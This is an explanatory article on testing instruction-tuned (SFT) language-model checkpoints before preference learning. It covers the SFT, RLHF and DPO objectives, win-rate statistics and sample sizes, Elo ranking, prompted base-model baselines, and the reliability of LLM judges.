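# Evaluating instruction-tuned language models before preference learning

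## What is an instruction-tuned model, and why test it before preference learning?

An instruction-tuned language model is one that developers have trained to carry out requests. They start with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text, and train it to imitate good answers to many example requests. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces an SFT model, which is usually an intermediate product. Developers then use preference learning, which trains the SFT model on judgements of which of two answers is better, to produce something close to the assistant that people use.

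An SFT run produces a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training), and someone has to choose one as the starting point for preference learning. There may also be several runs to choose from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes running each stage after base training several times with different learning rates and other settings. Later stages can take a lot of compute. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model at four weeks on 200 GPUs. Testing the candidates first takes much less compute than putting each of them through such a stage.

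### One instruction, three models

Fortune (2022) illustrated a problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, using a prompt almost identical to "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old." The model might well respond by writing more phrases of the same kind, which would be a reasonable continuation if the line came from a list of writing exercises on a web page. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

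A base model often already has the knowledge to answer a question. When Lambert prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then moves on to Jeb Bush, John McCain and calendar trivia. Base and instruction-tuned models have also become less distinct since GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data into a later phase of base training, so a recent base model may handle the moon-landing request tolerably well before any SFT.

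For SFT, developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good answer and put them into a fixed template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Training then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course that usually only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, and the prompt serves as context. *Select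 and Improve* (2026) states the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log-likelihood to maximise, starting from the base model. The validation loss is the average of the training loss over example answers held back from training.

After SFT, the model answers the question. An invented example is "Apollo 11 was the NASA mission that landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the lunar surface on 20 July 1969." This is true and on topic, but a six-year-old wouldn't get much from it. The SFT loss only raises the probability of the training example, token by token, and has no term for one answer being better than another.

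Preference learning adds the missing comparison. Suppose a second answer begins "A long time ago, three people rode a giant rocket to the Moon, and two of them got out and bounced around," and a labeler who reads both answers prefers this one. After training on many thousands of such judgements, the model produces answers like the second more often.

### The two objectives of preference learning

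In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model with weights $\phi$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the answer a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$. They usually assume that a labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when $y_w$ scores 2 points higher.

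The language model then trains to score well, under a penalty for drifting too far:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\ -\ \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers $y$ that the current model $\pi_\theta$ generates for prompts $x$ drawn from a dataset $D$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the current model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the current model's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalized.

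Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. They started from the known form of its best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. Putting the result into the labeler formula makes $Z(x)$ cancel, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

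$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ to the probability that the reference model gives to it. $D$ is now a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected answer's. At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both values of $s_\theta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every pair. This is true for any SFT checkpoint, so the starting loss can't be used to choose between checkpoints.

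### What the SFT model does in the next stage

The SFT model provides the starting weights for preference learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that made RLHF standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. Developers often build the reward model from the SFT weights too, by adding a layer that outputs a single number.

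The SFT model is also the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the SFT model's probabilities rather than replacing them, so the result depends heavily on the SFT model. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that good answers to some prompt get 0.5 more reward than the rest. The odds of a good answer then grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. An SFT model that gives a good answer once in ten tries ends up giving one about 94% of the time, but one that gives a good answer once in a thousand tries reaches only about 13%. Real training only approximates this solution, but the effect should be in the same direction.

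The SFT model often also generates the answers being compared. Most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from their SFT models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe built on Llama 3.1, compared its SFT model's answers with those of other models. A poor SFT checkpoint gives labelers poor answers to compare, and if the answers are nearly identical, labelers have no basis for preferring one.

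Preference learning always starts from the SFT model's weights, but it doesn't always use that model to write the answers or serve as the reference. For Olmo 3, Lambert notes, the preferred answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, so the SFT model wrote neither. Some variants of DPO, such as ORPO, drop the reference model. When a public preference dataset comes without the SFT model that wrote its answers, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers, which suggests they thought matching the model to the data was worth the extra step.

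Many pipelines now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and supplies the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program such as a unit test. Tülu 3 runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model that goes from SFT straight to 200 steps of RLVR, with no preference stage. The Olmo 3 team also trained a research variant by RLVR directly from the base model. The drift penalty is optional here too. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model does not use one.

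### Two kinds of test

In a prompted comparison, two models answer the same prompts, and a person or another language model judges which answer is better. Suppose models A and B answer 200 prompts, including the moon-landing instruction. If the judge prefers A's answer on 110 prompts, prefers B's on 70, and calls 20 ties, A's win rate is 60%, counting each tie as half a win. Ouyang and colleagues used win rate as their main measure, with their largest SFT model as the common opponent because its quality was near the middle of the models they compared.

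A scripted test has inputs written in advance and a fixed rule that decides the outcome. If the instruction is instead "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in exactly three sentences, without the word 'gravity'," a short program can count the sentences and search for the word to decide whether the answer passes. This requires no human judgment, and the same answer always gets the same result. But an answer can pass while being dull, wrong or far too hard for a child. A judge in the prompted comparison can notice all of these problems, but the result then depends on who judges.

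### Three purposes, and why they can conflict

One purpose of testing is to describe the model as it is. A developer who intends to release the SFT model needs this description, and so does anyone who wants to know what the next stage contributed. It applies only to that model, and its scores may not predict how later training will change them. For example, Lambert and colleagues scored their 405-billion-parameter model after each stage. On AlpacaEval 2, a prompted comparison adjusted for answer length, its win rate rose from 30.4% after SFT to 49.8% after DPO. On MATH, a scripted test of mathematics problems, its score fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR.

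Testing can also find faults to repair with more SFT. Lambert's lecture describes a loop: mix the available data, test, find the skills where the model is behind, write new examples for those skills, and mix again. An overall win rate doesn't help much here because it doesn't identify what went wrong. Not every fault is worth the effort, and Lambert thinks later stages can make up for some noise in the SFT data. The faults most worth fixing early are probably those where a good answer almost never appears, because even if preference learning multiplies a tiny probability, the result is still small. This is only a tendency. Ettinger and colleagues credit their preference stage, which used answers from outside models, with extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve.

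The remaining purpose is to predict which checkpoint will be best after preference learning. The best checkpoint now may not be the best one later. An invented example shows how this can happen, and researchers have also found reversals in real training runs.

Checkpoints A and B are tested on the same 100 prompts. A answers each prompt in much the same way every time. Its answers are always good on 60 prompts and almost never good on the other 40. B gives a good answer half the time on every prompt. A fixed rule defines a good answer, and the judge in the prompted comparison prefers a good answer to a bad one and otherwise calls a tie. The last two rows apply the formula for $\pi^*$, again with 0.5 more reward for a good answer.

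| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers now | 60% | 50% |
| Win rate against the other checkpoint | 55% | 45% |
| Prompts on which two samples differ in quality | about 0% | 50% |
| Good answers after preference learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60% | 99% |
| Good answers after preference learning, $\beta = 2$ | 60% | 56% |

Both kinds of test correctly rate A as the better model before preference learning, but A does not stay ahead afterward when $\beta$ is 0.1. Where A answers badly, it has no good alternative for training to strengthen, while B has one on every prompt. If the compared answers are sampled from the checkpoint itself, A is at a further disadvantage, because two of its samples for the same prompt give a labeler no reason to prefer either. When $\beta$ is 2, the penalty keeps both models close to where they started, and A stays ahead. The better starting point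 therefore depends partly on how far preference learning will move the model, which tests of the checkpoints alone can't measure.

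## How can the helpfulness of two models be compared on the same prompts?

The win rates in the invented example were exact, but a real prompted comparison only estimates the win rate. Choices about prompts, settings and ties can change the estimate by more than the true gap between two checkpoints.

The judge also needs a definition of "helpful". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely, asks for details it needs, and redirects requests based on a misunderstanding.

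### Running the comparison

The prompts should resemble what users will ask. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI API customers who had no prompts in the training data. Most of these prompts were for open-ended writing. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and labelers rated the resulting models below the ordinary SFT model on the customers' prompts. The models might well have ranked differently on a test built from academic tasks.

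Who writes the prompts also matters. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained a small Arabic–English model with and without about 2,800 extra SFT examples that scholars wrote to reflect Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Both versions then went through the same DPO stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra SFT data, but measures it after DPO. Three senior scholars supplied 50 test prompts each and judged every pair of answers. The version with the extra examples won 80% of the judgments on one scholar's prompts and 33% on another's.

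The next step is to remove prompts that the model saw in training. A search for exact copies misses paraphrases, so someone has to read the closest matches. Sencar and colleagues found no exact copies among their 150 test prompts, but six were close paraphrases of training prompts. They calculated that dropping all six would lower the win rate by at most two percentage points.

Each model needs the right chat template. Two checkpoints from one SFT run share a template, but a base model has none, so it may lose to an SFT model only because it struggles with the format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) shows how to check for this by repeating a comparison in different formats. It compares base models with their aligned versions on games such as bargaining, not on helpfulness. The base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model had its own format, and their lead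 shrank to 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both had the chat template.

Sampling settings can matter just as much. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, varied these settings on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The base version of Mistral 7B did reasonably well at temperature zero with a penalty on repetition, but much worse at some other settings. The instruction-tuned version scored about the same at every setting. Settings chosen for the tuned model can therefore make the base model look worse than it is.

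Giving each model its own decoding settings makes it harder to tell whether the model or the settings caused a difference in results. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models often beat their instruction-tuned versions on mathematics and clinical calculations. But the base models used a decoding method that deliberately tries several different first tokens, while the tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling, so some of the lead may come from the decoding. For two SFT checkpoints, the simplest choice is to use the same settings for both, ideally those that the next stage will use to generate answers.

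The judge should not be able to tell which model wrote which answer. Sencar and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the order of the answers in each pair. In the study by Askell and colleagues, people chatted with the models live and could have identified a faster model by its speed, so the researchers slowed the text to the speed of the slowest model.

Shuffling the order of the answers keeps a judge's preference for the first one from favoring either model on average, but the preference still adds noise. Showing each pair in both orders controls for it on every prompt, but requires twice as many judgments. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, did this to compare models fine-tuned on a selected tenth of a dataset with a model fine-tuned on all of it. If the judge's verdict flipped with the order, they gave neither model the win. Judges have other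 biases, such as favoring long answers, that shuffling doesn't correct.

### Counting the ties

With ties counted as half, the win rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses the same rule under the name "expected win rate". Han and Huang instead report wins minus losses, divided by $n$, plus one. That score is exactly twice $\hat p$. Their method's 1.215 for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, which they describe as a 21.5% improvement, is a win rate of about 61%.

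Sencar and colleagues gave their judges four verdicts to choose from: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both fail. Across 450 judgments, the model with the extra SFT examples won 51.3% and lost 14.4%, while both models were good in 19.8% and both failed in 14.4%. They report the win rate as 51.3%, but counting ties and shared failures as half a win gives 68%, and leaving them out gives 78%. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it counts these verdicts.

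Recording "both are good" and "both fail" as separate kinds of tie also helps identify what to fix. Either tie counts as half a win for each model, but only the shared failures show where the SFT data needs work.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, and the judge gives one verdict per prompt, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p) - t/4}{n}}$$

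where $t$ is the share of ties. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below $\hat p$ to 1.96 above. Suppose a new checkpoint wins 54% against the old one on 500 prompts without ties. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 49.6% to 58.4%, so the two may be equally good. If 20% of the prompts were ties, the same 54% would have an interval of 50.1% to 57.9%, because ties vary less than wins and losses do.

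It is better to do this calculation before collecting any answers. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, a comparison without ties needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

prompts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equal, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True win rate | Prompts needed for 80% power |
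|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 54% | 1,220 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. A comparison on the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench can reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or more, while one on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval can detect a win rate of about 55% or more. Neighboring checkpoints from one training run may well be too close in helpfulness for either set to separate. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, cites earlier evidence that standard test sets are too small for many of the differences that papers call significant.

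*Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025) reports a 54.48% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for one 1.4-billion-parameter model against another after the same instruction tuning. With 805 prompts, the formula gives an interval of about 51% to 58%, which just excludes 50%. This interval doesn't account for randomness in training. Fine-tuning the same two models again with the data in a different order would produce slightly different models, and perhaps a different win rate.

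Chance also enters through the answers. As Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out, the same prompt can turn out differently on repeated runs. Let $\theta$ be the probability that model A beats model B on a particular prompt when both answer afresh. With $K$ pairs of answers per prompt,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{K}\right)$$

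The variance and the average $\mathbb{E}$ are both taken over prompts. More answers per prompt shrink the right-hand term but not the left-hand one. In the 54% example, if $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, one pair of answers on each of 500 prompts gives a margin of ±4.4 points. Four pairs on each prompt reduce the margin to ±3.2, while spreading the same 2,000 judgments over 2,000 prompts reduces it to ±2.2. When new prompts are available, adding them is therefore better than collecting more answers per prompt.

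*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends drawing several answers per prompt and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. A model may behave differently at temperature zero than at the temperature people will use. Kher and colleagues sample more often on prompts where the result is still uncertain. To estimate on how many MT-Bench prompts one model would reliably win, they needed less than half as many answers as sampling every prompt equally would require.

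Several people's judgments of the same pair of responses should not be counted as if they came from separate prompts. Sencar and colleagues also tested adding their own preference data to the DPO stage. The model with the added data won 28.0% of 450 judgments and lost 20.9%, or about 126 wins to 94. If the judgments were independent and the models equally good, a lead this large would occur less than 2% of the time. But three people had judged each of 150 prompts. When the researchers took a majority vote on each prompt, the probability rose to 16.6%, and they called the result inconclusive. Part of the rise comes from information that voting discards, since a quarter of the prompts had no majority. A method that keeps all the judgments but groups them by prompt would lose less of this information.

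Testing two models on the same prompts allows a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because they tend to win and lose on the same prompts. Suppose two checkpoints are each compared with the same outside model on the same 500 prompts and win 54% and 50% of the comparisons. Treating these as separate experiments gives the four-point difference a margin of error of ±6.2 points. If the checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5, analyzing the difference prompt by prompt reduces the margin to ±4.4 points.

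*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes two recent findings. Wang (2025) showed that paired analysis can be several times more powerful, and Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of ±4.4 points should be between about ±7 and ±11. Picking the best of many checkpoints adds a further error, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

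### Turning many results into one ranking

Ten checkpoints make 45 possible pairs, and a developer may want one ranking without running them all. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

This has the same form as the formula that connects a reward model's scores to a labeler's choices, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer. Fitting finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Two checkpoints that were never compared directly can still get comparable scores if both were compared with the same other models.

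Many rankings multiply the scores by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Scores can level off among the strongest models because raters miss the differences between them. Askell and colleagues fitted Elo scores to about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. The scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed up to 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable and blamed the raters, who were crowdworkers with simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

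The model also assumes that strength is a single number. Suppose checkpoint A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The model then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. But A might beat C only 55% of the time, perhaps because the judge likes C's style when it appears next to A's. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores would then imply 55% for A against B, 55% for B against C, and 60% for A against C. The order is plausible, but each prediction is off by five points. The table of raw win rates is therefore worth keeping next to the scores.

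### Choosing the opponent

An earlier checkpoint from the same run is a good baseline for detecting small changes. The two models share a template and most of their training, so differences between their responses mainly reflect the extra training steps. The result is only relative, though, and a model that beats a poor checkpoint 60% of the time can still be poor.

Using a fixed outside model as the opponent lets a developer compare runs months apart. The opponent should be about as good as the candidates. A gain of 100 Elo points raises the win rate from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from 5% to 8.6% against one that wins 95% of the time. Detecting the smaller change takes about four times as many prompts. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a mid-ranked SFT model as their opponent.

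Human-written answers are often available for comparison, because developers hold back some SFT examples to compute the validation loss. SFT trains the model to imitate answers like these, so a model win rate near 50% against them suggests that more imitation would help little, and a much lower one suggests that more or better SFT would help. This only works if skilled people wrote the answers, so it doesn't apply to SFT data generated by another model. Hiding the source of each answer is also harder than when comparing two models, since a judge may recognize a person's style.

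The remaining comparison is with the base model given a good prompt, which best shows what SFT added. Without such a prompt, the base model loses to almost any SFT model, but often only because it continues the request instead of answering it. A prompt that shows a few questions with good answers fixes much of this without changing the weights. If the SFT model still wins, its lead doesn't come only from answering requests instead of continuing them.

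### What the prompted base model has shown

Askell and colleagues made this baseline well known with their HHH ("helpful, honest and harmless") prompt. It consists of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it against any test. Raters compared prompted base models with one another, not with SFT models, so the study established the method but did not measure what SFT adds. It left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to the form of a conversation. Raters liked the models less when the prompt was shortened to a single conversation. On coding tests, the full prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, so a long prompt can make a small base model an unfairly weak baseline.

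Ouyang and colleagues compared their trained models with both plain GPT-3 and GPT-3 prompted with a prefix of examples. Labelers ranked the models trained with RLHF highest, followed by the SFT model, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT, the final model, beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. On the Elo scale, those are leads of about 300 and 155 points, so the prompt alone closed roughly half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0 did only about as well as prompted GPT-3, though a comparison with plain GPT-3 alone would have made their fine-tuning look successful.

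Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a prompt could close the gap completely. They first took answers from a tuned Llama 2 model and checked, at each position, how the base model ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. It was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

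This is good evidence that the base model already has most of the content, but weaker evidence that it would give the same answer alone, because at every position it was given the tuned model's answer up to that point. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and the differences were largest near the start.

Lin and colleagues then built a prompt called URIAL, with a set of instructions and three carefully styled examples. GPT-4 graded most of the answers to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, so the results are average grades, not win rates. Mistral 7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official SFT version. Llama 2 70B with URIAL also scored higher than its RLHF version (4.74 against 4.67). URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's average from 2.90 to 4.33, which was still below its tuned versions.

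Later work supports a more modest claim about URIAL. Zhao and colleagues ran it on MT-Bench with more base models, and the tuned version had the higher average score in every pair. The gap was small for the two models where Lin and colleagues had found URIAL ahead, and large for newer ones. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning. The sampling settings also explained a good part of URIAL's success. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the opening questions without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

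Most official tuned models have also been through preference learning, so these gaps overstate the contribution of SFT. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, included EuroLLM, a model family tuned without preference learning. They used Lin and colleagues' test prompts in English, again with a GPT-4 model as judge. The figures are average grades out of 5, excluding safety.

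| Model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version | Did tuning include preference learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 4.27 | 4.29 | No |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.96 | 3.28 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.85 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | 4.20 | Yes |

For EuroLLM 9B, instruction tuning added almost nothing to the average grade. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that preference learning explains much of the difference between the families. But the families also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so two pairs of models aren't enough to confirm this. Tuning helped more outside English. EuroLLM's gap grew to 0.36 in Spanish and 0.32 in French, although using six or twelve examples in the prompt instead of three removed most of it.

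Averages can also hide useless answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted answers that never stopped or that contained code nobody had asked for. Llama 3.2 1B made such errors on 13.4% of prompts even with URIAL, and the tuned version made fewer. An SFT model may therefore be much more dependable than a prompted base model even when the two tie on average.

Using the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning gives the cleanest estimate of what SFT adds. Zhao and colleagues prompted base models with examples from one high-quality dataset and separately fine-tuned them on the same examples. On MT-Bench's opening questions, the two methods were about equally good for Mistral 7B up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best result. With a few dozen good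 examples, a prompt may therefore do as much for a first answer as SFT does, but SFT can use thousands of examples and doesn't need a long prompt with every request.

After SFT, a model can become more helpful in conversation while getting no better, or even worse, at finding a correct answer in many tries. Munjal and colleagues measured pass@20, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts is correct, on a set of clinical calculations. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 51.7% and the instruction-tuned version 44.9%, though the two were decoded differently, which may have affected the comparison.

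### Why long conversations may turn out differently

Most prompted comparisons stop after one answer. Lin and colleagues thought URIAL could handle longer conversations, but they supported this with a single case study. Zhao and colleagues had scores for MT-Bench's follow-up questions, which put URIAL behind in the two pairs where it had been ahead.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: tuned |
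|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |

A likely cause is that URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more single-answer examples to the prompt made second answers worse, while fine-tuning on the same examples made them better. Testing only first answers would not have shown this.

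Small differences can also build up over a conversation. Suppose one checkpoint has a 98% chance of staying on track at each turn, another has a 95% chance, and neither recovers from a mistake. A judge would need many prompts to tell them apart by their first answers. After 20 turns, the first is still on track in 67% of conversations and the second in 36%. Real models sometimes recover, and users correct them, so the true gap could be much smaller.

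Comparing two models over several turns is difficult because their replies differ, so they no longer face the same prompts. If each model continues its own conversation, the second question may suit one history better than the other. If both continue a shared history, the questions match, but at least one model has to build on answers it didn't write, and the comparison can miss a checkpoint's tendency to be thrown off by its own earlier answers. Askell and colleagues collected three to five comparisons per conversation and warned that a weak model's poor early answers might affect what came later. MT-Bench avoids most of these difficulties by stopping at two turns, so it doesn't show how two checkpoints would compare after ten or twenty.

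## How far can a model's verdict on two answers be trusted?

Few developers can pay people to compare thousands of answers for every checkpoint, so they usually use another language model as the judge. The judge's random errors matter less as the number of prompts grows, but any consistent bias remains. For example, if the judge rates long answers too highly and one checkpoint writes longer answers, using ten times as many prompts gives a more precise win rate that is still biased in that checkpoint's favor.

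### How to prompt a judge

The simplest prompt gives the judge a user's request and two answers labeled A and B, and asks for a verdict of A, B or tie in a machine-readable format. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the variant used in AlpacaEval. It records the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer and averages this over the prompts, so a close call counts as about half a win.

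Developers can give the judging model a list of criteria (a rubric), a reference answer, or an instruction to reason before deciding. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several of these options against expert judgments on texts averaging about 9,000 tokens. When the task was to check a final answer, a reference raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 82%. A rubric raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews. Most requests in a helpfulness comparison have no single correct answer, so the large gain from references rarely applies.

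The best prompt also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. Asking for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, and showing each pair in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%. The same changes raised GPT-4o's agreement only from 65.0% to 65.7%.

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to check its verdicts, because the explanations can make a coherent case for the wrong answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave people the explanations without the answers and asked which answer each explanation favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers still recovered that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%.

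### How to measure agreement with people

To validate a judge, developers collect human verdicts on a sample of pairs and count how often the judge gives the same one. This percentage can look good by chance. In the dataset that Mikhailov and colleagues built, people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. Always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion matched people 66.0% of the time, and only one of twelve judges did better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

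$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently, each with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Soumik's best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.549, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 36%.

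The percentage of pairs on which a model agrees with people also needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the original MT-Bench study. Two people agreed on 81–82% of pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 80–85%, so GPT-4 matched a person about as well as another person did. If people agreed with each other 95% of the time, 80% would be a poor result.

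If each person independently picks the better answer with probability $a$, two people agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 81% then implies that $a$ is about 0.89, so even a judge that always picked the better answer would agree with any one person only about 89% of the time.

Both percentages have to be calculated from the same pairs, with ties counted the same way. Soumik counted a tie as a third verdict that had to match exactly, so his lower figures don't show that newer judges are worse than GPT-4 was. Mikhailov and colleagues had one person label each pair, so it is unclear how close their best judge's 68.8% is to the limit.

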